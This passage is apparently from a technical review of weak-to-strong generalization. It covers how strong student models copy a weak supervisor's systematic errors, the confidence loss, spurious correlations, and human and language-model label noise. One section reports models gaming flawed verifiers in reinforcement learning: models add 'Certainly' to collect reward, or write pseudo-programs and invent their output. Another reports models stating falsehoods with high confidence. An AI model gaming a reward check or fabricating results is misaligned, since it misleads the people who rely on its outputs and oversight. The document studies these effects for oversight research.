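To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions, even against the weak label:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability for one of the two classes, say "correct", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the student's probability equals the target, and α is the weight on the student's own prediction.

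The weight starts at 0 and rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold adjusts so that half the predictions in each batch round up to 1, which suits tasks with two equally common classes.

The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target:

(1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x)

The table applies this to three false answers from the running example, with α at 0.75 and the threshold near 0.5. All the probabilities are for the label "correct", so a lower target is better for these answers. In plain training, the target would be the supervisor's probability.

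| False answer | Supervisor | Student now | Blended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the student still rejects it | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Cited, and the student has learned to accept it | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Uncited, and only the student is wrong | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

In the first row, the loss works as intended. Plain training would push the student towards the supervisor's mistake, but with the blended target the student can keep rejecting the answer. With α at 0.5, the target would be 0.495, which barely favours rejecting it.

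On language tasks, the loss reduced agreement mainly because students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which on a two-choice task means that the student repeated fewer than half of the errors. The loss also reduced the decline during training. For large gaps between supervisor and student, stopping training based on true labels beat stopping based on weak labels by 15 points of PGR without the loss, but only by about 5 with it.

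The loss helped most with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, raising median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. It also helped little, or did harm, on some data sets where the gap was small or where larger models did worse even with true labels.

The effects were modest in tests on smaller open models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, and the loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 data sets. The average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), though we would expect little effect at that size from the original results. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for GPT-2 students, with α at only 0.2.

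### Can the loss strengthen a student's own errors?

The loss can reinforce mistakes, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. Where the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, the blended target pulls the student away from the correct label and makes it more confident in its mistake. Where both are wrong, the loss adds the student's confidence in the wrong label to the supervisor's.

Among errors that the student doesn't share at the start, the loss probably protects least against those the student learns fastest. Training begins with plain imitation because α starts at 0, and for the largest students, the target in the first row falls below 0.5 only after about 13% of training. A student that learns the citation rule before then moves to the second row, where the loss reinforces the rule.

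Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, so that the student could match the weak labels just by repeating it. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss still helped on several tasks, but in most cases the students learned to repeat the verdict.

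*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) raises a more general objection. It assumes that the student's original knowledge and the weak labels are both biased, and finds that no mixture of the two will generally converge on the truth as data grow. A mixture can still be more accurate than either source, as the language-task results suggest, but if both sources share an error, changing the mixing weight α cannot remove it.

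Trusting the student has another drawback when training is meant to change how the student behaves. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) could not alter the training loss of GPT-4o-mini, so it approximated the method by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the student. The student became more accurate than with the teacher's answers alone, but it learned less of the style the teacher was supposed to teach.

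### Copying in newer models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use a cleaner measure of copying than overall agreement. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the original language tasks using the confidence loss. They then looked at the questions the supervisor got wrong but the student got right when trained on true labels, which excludes most questions that were too hard for the student.

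On those questions, the weakly supervised students were right 71.9% of the time. With two classes, as in the original version of these tasks, the other 28.1% of their answers matched the supervisor's error. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since two training runs on true labels would also disagree on a few questions. But the result suggests that students trained with the confidence loss still copy a substantial minority of the errors they could have avoided.

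The students also benefited from following their supervisors. On questions where the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. A method that suppressed all imitation would lose these improvements. Goel and colleagues also found that students gained less on tasks where their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy.

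In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that three series of language models also overfit to weak labels on two mathematics benchmarks.

*ErrOPD* (2026) measures how often students copy one known systematic error, though in distillation rather than weak-to-strong training. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen3 teachers to cut some lists short after the seventh item. One teacher made this error in 48.3% of its answers, and its student made it in 25.2% after 42 training steps. Another teacher made it in 77.9% of its answers, and its student made it in 62.8%. The students' error rates fluctuated during training, however, and both were 76% at step 28.

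Those students trained with forward KL, a loss that penalises a student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher often produces. Students trained with reverse KL, which penalises outputs the teacher would rarely produce, did not pick up the error from either teacher within 42 steps, so copying depends on the training objective as well as on the models. A student that never cuts a list short gets little practice at doing so under reverse KL. In weak-to-strong training with GPT-2-series models, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* also found that a reverse version of the usual loss consistently gave better students.

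Other recent work reports only PGR, which doesn't separate errors the student copied from new ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task, with Qwen3-4B as the student, and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 on the same problem, helped by repeated scores based on hidden true labels.

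None of these newer experiments tests whether larger students copy less. The students in the study by Goel and colleagues were all of similar size, and EleutherAI used only one student. The evidence for the trend still comes from GPT-4-family models trained on fairly small sets of weak labels, and the distillation results give reason to doubt that the trend would hold with much more data.

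## How much does the pattern of the errors matter when their number is fixed?

Besides testing natural supervisors, Burns and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which they chose the errors themselves. They kept the number of wrong labels fixed and varied which labels were wrong, or how easily the student could predict them. Although the labels were equally accurate, some students barely improved on their supervisor, while others far outperformed it.

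The running example shows how large this effect can be. Its supervisor mislabels 950 of 10,000 answers. Suppose the student can represent both truth and citations, and learns to predict the most common label for each kind of answer. The cases in the table differ only in how the 950 errors arise.

| Source of the 950 errors | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 90.5% | 100% | 1 |
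| 500 from the citation rule, 450 random | 90.5% | 95% | 0.47 |
| All from the citation rule | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |

In the last row, 1,900 answers include a citation, and half of those are false. PGR can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1 for the same number of wrong labels.

### Errors the student can predict perfectly

In the first experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. A mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family represents each question internally as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers, and training it leaves the model unchanged.

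Each weak supervisor was a probe that took only the first k numbers as input, while the student took all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly, errors included, by using the same weights on the first k numbers and zero weight on the rest. The supervisors were trained on 10,000 questions with true labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

| Weak labels | What the student learned |
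|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers | Little more than the supervisor knew |
| True labels, with random flips to match the supervisor's accuracy | Much more than the labels' accuracy would suggest |
| Answers from a supervisor with 300 numbers, plus random flips | About as much as that supervisor knew before the flips |

When the student was trained on the supervisor's own answers, it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was correct, which suggests that the student was copying errors. Agreement stayed a little below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

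A short calculation explains all three results. If each label has the same chance ε of a random flip, then

P(weak label = truth | input) = 1 − ε.

As long as ε is below one half, the truth is the most likely label for every input, and a student with enough data can learn it. When a simulable supervisor provides the labels, the most likely label is whatever the supervisor would answer. Adding random flips to its answers gives

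P(weak label = supervisor's answer | input) = 1 − ε,

so the student can remove the flips but has no reason to go beyond the supervisor.

This makes a good PGR harder to interpret. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time, and a researcher then flips 20% of its labels at random. The flips make some right labels wrong and correct some wrong ones, so the labels end up 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% accurate. A student that removes only the random noise scores 80%. With a ceiling of 90%, its PGR relative to the noisy labels is 12 ÷ 22, or about 0.55, even though it has corrected none of the supervisor's own mistakes.

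Li and Cai give a mathematical example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. In the second case, training makes the student worse than its supervisors.

A linear probe is an imperfect stand-in for a strong student because it starts with no bias toward correct answers, whereas a large language model may already have learned many of them. The probe experiment could therefore exaggerate how much a strong student copies its supervisor's errors. But when Burns and colleagues used linear probes with natural weak supervisors, the results broadly resembled those from full fine-tuning, so the use of a probe probably doesn't explain the effect.

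### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

In the second experiment, Burns and colleagues went back to fine-tuning language models. For each data set, they flipped some of the true labels to make five artificial sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model's labels.

| Label set | Labels that are wrong | What a student must do to copy the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Those the small model got wrong | Predict the small model's habits |
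| Random | A random selection | Memorise each one |
| Longest prompt | Those on the longest inputs | Notice the length and reverse the answer |
| Shortest prompt | Those on the shortest inputs | Notice the length and reverse the answer |
| Ceiling model unconfident | Those where the ceiling model was least sure | Recognise hard cases and choose the wrong side |
| Ceiling model confidently correct | Those where the ceiling model was most sure and right | Reverse its answer on the clearest cases |

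PGR varied widely between these sets. Errors that were harder for the student to imitate generally led to better results from plain training.

The pattern of errors also affected how accuracy changed during training. With the weak model's labels, accuracy often rose and then fell, as described earlier. With the longest-prompt labels, students overfitted much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the signal in the labels without learning the mistakes. The confidence loss could help even when errors were easy to imitate.

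The closest evidence here on the citation error is how quickly students overfit on the longest prompts. The length error is in one respect harder to copy, because a student has to work out the true answer and then reverse it, while copying the citation error takes no judgement about truth. If students learn the length error quickly, they may well learn the citation error at least as fast. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the labels on long prompts still contain full information about the truth in reversed form, and a student may find a consistent reversal fairly easy to learn.

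The set built from the ceiling model's most confident right answers should be much easier to detect. A student with similar knowledge would assign those labels very low probability at the start of training, so a small-loss filter could catch them if the developer applied it early. The errors on the ceiling model's least confident answers would not stand out like this. A method's success on one of these sets is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another.

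Burns and colleagues warn against choosing a convenient error pattern. Random errors lead to excellent results, but they don't resemble the errors people would make when supervising a far more capable model.

### The supervisor's verdict in the prompt

In the third experiment, the extreme case from the previous section, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt. Average PGR fell close to zero, with or without the confidence loss.

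The comparison isolates the effect of predictability unusually well because the labels, their errors and the student's prior knowledge all stayed the same. Adding the verdict made the supervisor easy to predict, which removed nearly all the benefit of a more capable student. Knowing the right answer from general training did not keep the student from learning the supervisor's errors when copying was this easy.

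The experiment can't show how often ordinary supervision comes close to this extreme. Real supervisors seldom write their verdicts into the input. In the experiment, the verdict also predicted every label, right or wrong, so the student didn't need to learn the task. In the running example, the citation predicts the label on only 10% of answers, and the student still has to judge whether the other 90% are true.

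The extreme case is relevant to Burns and colleagues' caution that future models may find human errors easier to imitate. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing and may be able to predict people's judgements well, but this training does much less to teach them how a particular small model goes wrong. If a future model could predict its human supervisor's verdict from the question alone, it would have much the same information as the students in this experiment, even if nobody added it to the prompt.

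### The same comparison in newer experiments

A fixed number of errors can do more harm when they follow even a simple pattern. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to read a message and pick one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support request. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples. They corrupted 548 of the labels in two ways and tested the resulting models on 1,065 new examples.

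Replacing each of these labels with a random wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.4 points from 86.9%. Using the wrong option that clean models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. The second method would, for instance, relabel a block of login questions as password questions.

In both cases, the correct label was still the most common one for each class, so a student with unlimited data could in principle learn it despite the errors. With a few thousand examples, the concentrated errors did about twice as much harm. These errors depended only on the class, so they had less structure than the citation error.

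The size of the difference is uncertain, since Khan and Misri trained only one model on each set of corrupted labels. They also identified the confusable options partly from the test examples, which could exaggerate the difference. And the experiment doesn't separate the effect of putting all the wrong labels on one option from the effect of that option being plausible.

The pattern matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and a checking program, called a verifier, rewards those it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, notes that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one.

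Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums of several decimal numbers, where a perfect verifier is easy to build. They planted errors in the verifier, trained two models with it, and measured how often the models then gave the right answer.

| Verifier used in training | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 16.2% | 20.6% |
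| No errors | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The verifier that accepts "Certainly" closely resembles the grader that accepts any citation. Models trained with it began their answers with the word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy stopped improving early because they received full reward whether or not the answers were correct. Models trained with the verifier that accepts "python" learned to write something like a program and then invent its output, which destroyed their ability to do the task.

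The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo.

The consistency of the error also mattered. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

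Mistaken rewards can multiply in reinforcement learning because the model produces the examples that the verifier judges. For the near-miss errors, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. A student that learns from a fixed set of weak labels can't create new errors this way, so these results probably overstate the harm in ordinary weak-to-strong training. They apply directly if a developer trains a reward model on weak labels and then uses it for reinforcement learning. For example, a reward model that had learned the citation rule would reward the next model for adding citations.

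### Errors linked to a minority group

In the studies so far, the researchers planted the errors or controlled them directly. A more natural source of errors is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. In a standard example, most photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand. Cows on sand and camels on grass form a minority group, and a classifier that relies on the background tends to get them wrong.

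In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei study how weak-to-strong training is affected by the size of the minority group, which can differ between the data used to train the supervisor and the data the supervisor labels for the student.

Their theory uses linear regression. The supervisor and student can both represent the right answer, but the supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy labels, so its fit is slightly wrong. The supervisor's representation also mixes the object with the group, while the student's keeps them more separate.

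The result is simplest when the supervisor and student represent the group in entirely different ways and the student has plenty of weak labels. The supervisor's squared error minus the student's is then proportional to

k + D × [(t − s)² − (u − s)²].

Here s, u and t are the minority group's shares of the supervisor's training data, the student's data and the test data, respectively, and k is the number of dimensions the supervisor uses to represent the group. D measures how far apart the majority and minority are in that representation, relative to the spread within each group.

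The student gains k because it doesn't inherit the noise in dimensions it can't represent. It also avoids the supervisor's penalty of (t − s)² for a test set that differs from the supervisor's training data. But it incurs a penalty of (u − s)² if its own data differ from the supervisor's.

An invented case with s = 0.4, t = 0.5, k = 2 and D = 40 shows how the balance changes.

| Minority share of the student's data | Student's gain, in relative units |
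|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | −1.2 |

The penalty arises because a fitted model is most reliable near the average of its training data. When a line is fitted to points, for example, a small error in its slope matters little near the middle of the points and more at the edges. This student can't represent the supervisor's version of the group, so it learns the supervisor's average answer across its own data. If the mix of groups in those data is very different from the mix in the supervisor's training data, that average comes from a region where the supervisor is less reliable.

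More weak labels help the student estimate this average more precisely, but they contain the same error because they come from the same supervisor. In the last row, the student would do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

In other models, more labels can do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that when a supervisor and student have the same capacity, the student does better only with an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few it lacks information, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise. When the student has more features than the supervisor, extra weak labels still hurt in some conditions but help in others.

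Liu, Dong and Lei tested their theory on four image collections. In Waterbirds, land birds usually appear against land and waterbirds against water, and only 5% of the original training images break this pattern. In the other three, age is correlated with gender, objects with backgrounds, and cats or dogs with indoor or outdoor scenes. They formed ten supervisor-student pairs from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final classification layer of each model.

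When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, increasing the minority share of the student's data raised the student's gain in 36 of 40 combinations of model pair and image collection. But when the supervisor was trained on the original unbalanced data, switching the student to balanced data lowered the gain in 32 of 40. The supervisor and the test set stayed the same within each comparison, so a lower gain meant a less accurate student.

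These experiments didn't hold the number of errors fixed. An unbalanced supervisor probably makes more errors when it has more minority images to label, and those extra errors may account for some of the decline. This explanation fits the results with a balanced supervisor less well, because that supervisor is less likely to do worse on the minority group.

### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

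Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the minority group. It has three steps.

1. Train the student on the weak labels as usual.
2. Keep the examples on which the student's predictions are most confident.
3. Retrain the student on the weak labels for those examples, using a loss that gives less weight to labels the student finds unlikely.

The loss is the generalized cross-entropy,

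L = (1 − p^q) ÷ q,

where p is the student's probability for the weak label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, it multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. If q is 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.01 has only about 4% of its usual influence.

The researchers tried the remedy in two situations: an unbalanced supervisor with balanced data for the student, and the reverse. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, image collection and situation.

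| Image collection | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +7.0% | +21.1% |
| Age and gender | +4.3% | +3.8% |
| Cats and dogs | +7.5% | +7.7% |
| Objects and backgrounds | +11.7% | No defined worst group |

These are relative improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a 7% improvement on 80% accuracy would give 85.6%. On Waterbirds, the method's average relative improvement also exceeded that of the confidence loss by more than 5 percentage points.

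With an unbalanced supervisor, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples. Dropping the selection step lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points across the four collections, whereas replacing the new loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1 point or less. In the reverse situation, the two parts contributed more equally.

The method needs no group labels for training, but its settings have to be chosen well. Liu, Dong and Lei tried several values of q and several shares of examples to keep, and when they needed a validation set, they took it from the balanced test images. A developer with only weak labels would have to choose these settings another way.

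### Why does confidence help there?

Confidence helped because the student was unsure about the examples the supervisor mislabeled. With an unbalanced supervisor, the examples the student was most confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct weak labels.

A likely reason is that the object and the background suggest the same label in most images, such as a waterbird on water, and the supervisor usually gives that label. They conflict in the remaining images, such as a waterbird on land. If the supervisor follows the bird in some of these images and the background in others, its labels are mixed, and the student learns to give intermediate probabilities. The student's low confidence then marks the group that contains most of the errors.

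By removing minority images, selection also brings the student's data closer to the unbalanced mix the supervisor was trained on, and the theory predicts that this will increase the gain. That benefit depends on the supervisor's training data as well as on the accuracy of the selected labels.

The citation error causes no such conflict in the labels, because the supervisor accepts every cited answer. Keeping the examples on which the student is most confident would therefore keep all 500 systematic errors, as selecting by the supervisor's confidence did.

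The new loss wouldn't make up for this. With q at 0.7, it cuts the influence of each random error to about 12% of its usual value, because the student assigns those labels low probability. Each systematic error keeps more than 99% of its influence, so retraining would reinforce the citation rule.

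## Do people and language models make errors of this kind?

People and language models both make errors with one or two of the three properties: high confidence, dependence on the input and a learnable rule. Their errors often depend on the input, and networks can fit them quickly. Some are made with high confidence, or by several models at once. Few studies check for all three properties in the same set of labels, so nobody knows how common the full combination is.

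### People labelling photographs

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labelled each image. The images already had official labels, so the researchers could count the workers' mistakes. They published the new labels as CIFAR-10N.

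Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time. To test whether these errors depended only on the class, the researchers sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures. Under class-conditional noise, an image of a deer would have the same chance of getting any particular wrong label in all five groups. The human error rates varied between groups far more than would be expected under that assumption (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

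The published totals show that all three workers were right on 59.79% of the images and gave the same label on 60.27%, so they agreed on a wrong label for 0.48%, or about 240 images. Independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would produce only about three such images, so people do share mistakes. But more than 99% of the unanimous labels were right, so agreement is strong evidence that a label is correct on this task. Some of the 240 images may have a wrong official label.

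Wei and colleagues trained the same network on human labels and on artificial labels with the same error rates for each pair of classes.

| Human labels used | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker's label | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

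Human errors did more damage than artificial ones at every error rate. The network also memorised them more readily, counting a picture as memorised when the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. Wei and colleagues think this happens because people mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, whereas artificial errors can fall on any picture in the class.

The last row exaggerates the problem, since no worker produced those labels. Some training methods also performed well despite the errors. Divide-Mix, which picks out suspicious labels and trains on those images without relying on the labels, reached 92.6%, compared with 95.4% on correct labels. It did almost as well with human errors as with artificial ones. This suggests that most of the mislabelled images resembled others with correct labels, unlike the false cited answers in the running example, which all have the same wrong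 label.

The researchers found errors closer to this kind in CIFAR-100N, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where one worker labeled each image. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the label people chose most often was wrong. A student that learned the most common label for each class would copy those errors. Other disagreements with the official labels are not clearly mistakes. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but people tend to choose "man".

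### Mistakes in marking names

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, made a similar comparison for named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and classifying each as a person, a place, an organisation or something else. They gathered six sets of flawed labels for the same 5,885 news sentences, plus a corrected set. For each flawed set, they made an artificial version in which the same classes were confused at similar rates but the mistakes were placed at random.

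They trained a language model on each set and tested it on correctly labelled text. The table gives each model's F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names the model found. The model trained on the corrected labels scored 94.0.

| Source of the labels | Noise in the real labels | F1 with real errors | F1 with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
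| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, right label used if any worker gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matching against lists of known names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Hand-written rules and older models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

Real errors did more harm than artificial ones in five of the six cases, even though the artificial sets contained slightly more noise. The experts' errors affected only about one name in twenty but lowered the model's score by 4.2 points, while a similar amount of artificial noise lowered it by 0.3. Real mistakes were also more plausible. In a sentence about cycling, for example, people marked "Swiss" as a place, while the artificial process marked "Grand Prix" as one.

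The researchers next trained the model for 100 epochs and compared its predictions with both the flawed and the corrected labels. With artificial noise, the predictions at first matched the corrected labels better, even though the model was training on the flawed ones. Small-loss filters depend on that early phase. With real noise, the predictions matched the flawed labels better from the first measurement on.

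Merdjanovska and colleagues measured only at the end of each epoch, so they could have missed a short early phase. The reward-modelling students described earlier rose and fell within a single epoch. But the result also held for German text, a smaller model and a model with no general training.

The usual checks recovered little of the F1 lost to label errors. Average F1 over the six flawed sets was 74.4 with ordinary training. Stopping at the best epoch, which requires correct test labels, raised it to 75.1, and confident learning gave no improvement. Training only on sentences whose labels were all correct gave 84.7, so these sentences were enough to train a much better model.

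The crowd labels also show a limit of checking whether workers agree. Even when the researchers used the right label wherever at least one worker had given it, they recovered only about 80% of the true names. Most of the remaining errors were names that nobody had marked. Comparing the workers' answers cannot reveal these omissions, though workers may have missed the names through inattention rather than by following a rule.

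### Consistent annotators who were often wrong

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but they were right on only 60% of the 100 test pairs and 53.8% of the 48 training pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

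Consistency here means that no annotator's labels contradicted each other, as they would if someone chose post A over post B and later chose B over A. It doesn't mean that the five annotators agreed. This check, like shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question, can reveal that someone always picks the post on the left, but not that someone assumes posts about sport are by men. The annotators could have relied on a misleading cue like this, but the figures don't identify one or measure how sure the annotators were.

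### Labels from language models

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and some of their errors follow known rules. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that language models tend to favour options listed first and options that are longer and more detailed. A student could easily learn either preference, and shuffling the options would expose only the preference for those listed first.

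On other tasks, the main type of error varies a lot. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, used two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, to label names in four text collections. They kept three sets of labels for each collection, made with different prompts or models.

| Collection | Most common error in each of the three label sets, with its share of all errors |
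|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | Missed names (31%), false names (36%), missed names (58%) |
| NoiseBench news sentences | Wrong type (29%), wrong type (50%), false names (43%) |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | Missed names (63%), missed names (54%), missed names (49%) |
| Wikigold | False names (32%), false names (64%), false names (46%) |

On the news sentences, the same model produced all three label sets, and changing the prompt was enough to shift its most common error from wrong types to false names (words or phrases it marked as names by mistake). Comparing labels from very different prompts could therefore expose some of these errors. On BC5CDR, missed names were the most common error for both models under every prompt, so the same comparison might reveal less.

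Student models trained on such labels scored within roughly three F1 points of the large models that supplied the labels. Correct labels would have added 9 to 17 points to the students' scores. The students were much smaller than their supervisors, so the result doesn't show what a stronger student would copy.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tried four standard noise-robust losses, including the generalized cross-entropy that Liu, Dong and Lei used in their remedy, but these barely helped. Average F1 on each collection changed by at most 0.4 points, apart from one gain of 0.9.

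Their own method ignores a label when the student disagrees with it but isn't confident in its own answer. It uses separate thresholds for words the supervisor marked as names and words it left unmarked. The best version for each collection gained between 0.8 and 2.0 points. Choosing that version in advance would require knowing the main type of error, which takes some correct labels to measure. The method also keeps every label the student agrees with, so it would keep a systematic error once the student had learned it.

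In an experiment that used perfect knowledge of which NoiseBench training labels were wrong, removing all the wrong labels brought the student close to the score it would get from clean labels. Removing only the wrong labels that still differed from the student's predictions helped less, because this left in the errors that the student had already learned to reproduce.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, compared language-model errors with artificial ones on SemEval, a task with nine types of relationship between words. About half the labels were wrong in each case. They tested Co-teaching and JoCoR, two methods that each train a pair of networks and select examples with low loss.

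| Source of the errors | Plain training | Co-teaching | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Artificial, instance-dependent | 59.8% | 67.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 51.6% | 52.5% | 53.3% |

Both methods worked well on artificial errors, even instance-dependent ones, but added less than two points on Llama's errors. Artificial instance-dependent noise may therefore be a poor substitute for the errors a language model makes. Plain training also worked better with artificial errors. The student was far more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but only slightly more accurate than Llama when the errors were Llama's.

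Ye and colleagues also found that different language models confused similar pairs of classes on this task, which suggests the errors reflect how the classes relate to each other. A method that looks up the labels of similar texts and then refines doubtful labels reached 64.3% on Llama's labels, so many of the errors were recoverable. The small-loss methods did better in some other settings, and their effect on accuracy ranged from −1.7 to +4.4 points across all the tasks and language models tested.

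### Confident and repeated errors

Studies of hallucination, in which a language model states something false, provide the best evidence on confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed across models and data sets that a model can give a false answer with high certainty even when it has the correct knowledge.

*HACK* (2025) estimates how often language models are highly certain when they hallucinate on questions where they have the right knowledge. The share ranged from 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Confidence was still informative, because at every threshold tested, models were certain more often when they answered correctly than when they hallucinated.

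The difference between 9% and 43% matters a lot to a developer who keeps only confident labels. Suppose that 10% of a supervisor's labels are wrong and that 80% of its right labels pass the confidence check. Keeping only the labels that pass lowers the error rate to 1.2% if 9% of the wrong labels pass, but only to 5.6% if 43% do. These figures assume that all of the supervisor's errors behave like the ones in *HACK*, which excludes errors caused by missing knowledge.

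Tan and colleagues sampled answers at a fairly low temperature of 0.5, which limits how much answers vary, so some of the self-consistent errors they counted might not persist under more random sampling. They don't settle the cause, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. Repeated sampling can't distinguish a common misconception, which could affect many questions in the same way, from an isolated false fact, which would affect only one.

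### Errors shared between models

Asking a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one of its data sets, which covers 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so two wrong models choosing at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed considerably more often than that, especially if they were accurate or shared a developer or architecture. At the extreme, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

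Complete agreement on a wrong answer seems rare. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 of them. On only seven questions did at least 36 models choose the same wrong option, and in six of those cases the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. A label is therefore worth checking when nearly every model chooses the same other answer.

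### How Goel and colleagues measure similarity

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. To separate this from shared mistakes, Goel and colleagues developed a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate observed agreement, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer option, adds the products, and averages over the questions. The result is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the two being compared, if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for such models and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence. It counts two models that choose different wrong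 answers as disagreeing, whereas some earlier measures ignored that difference.

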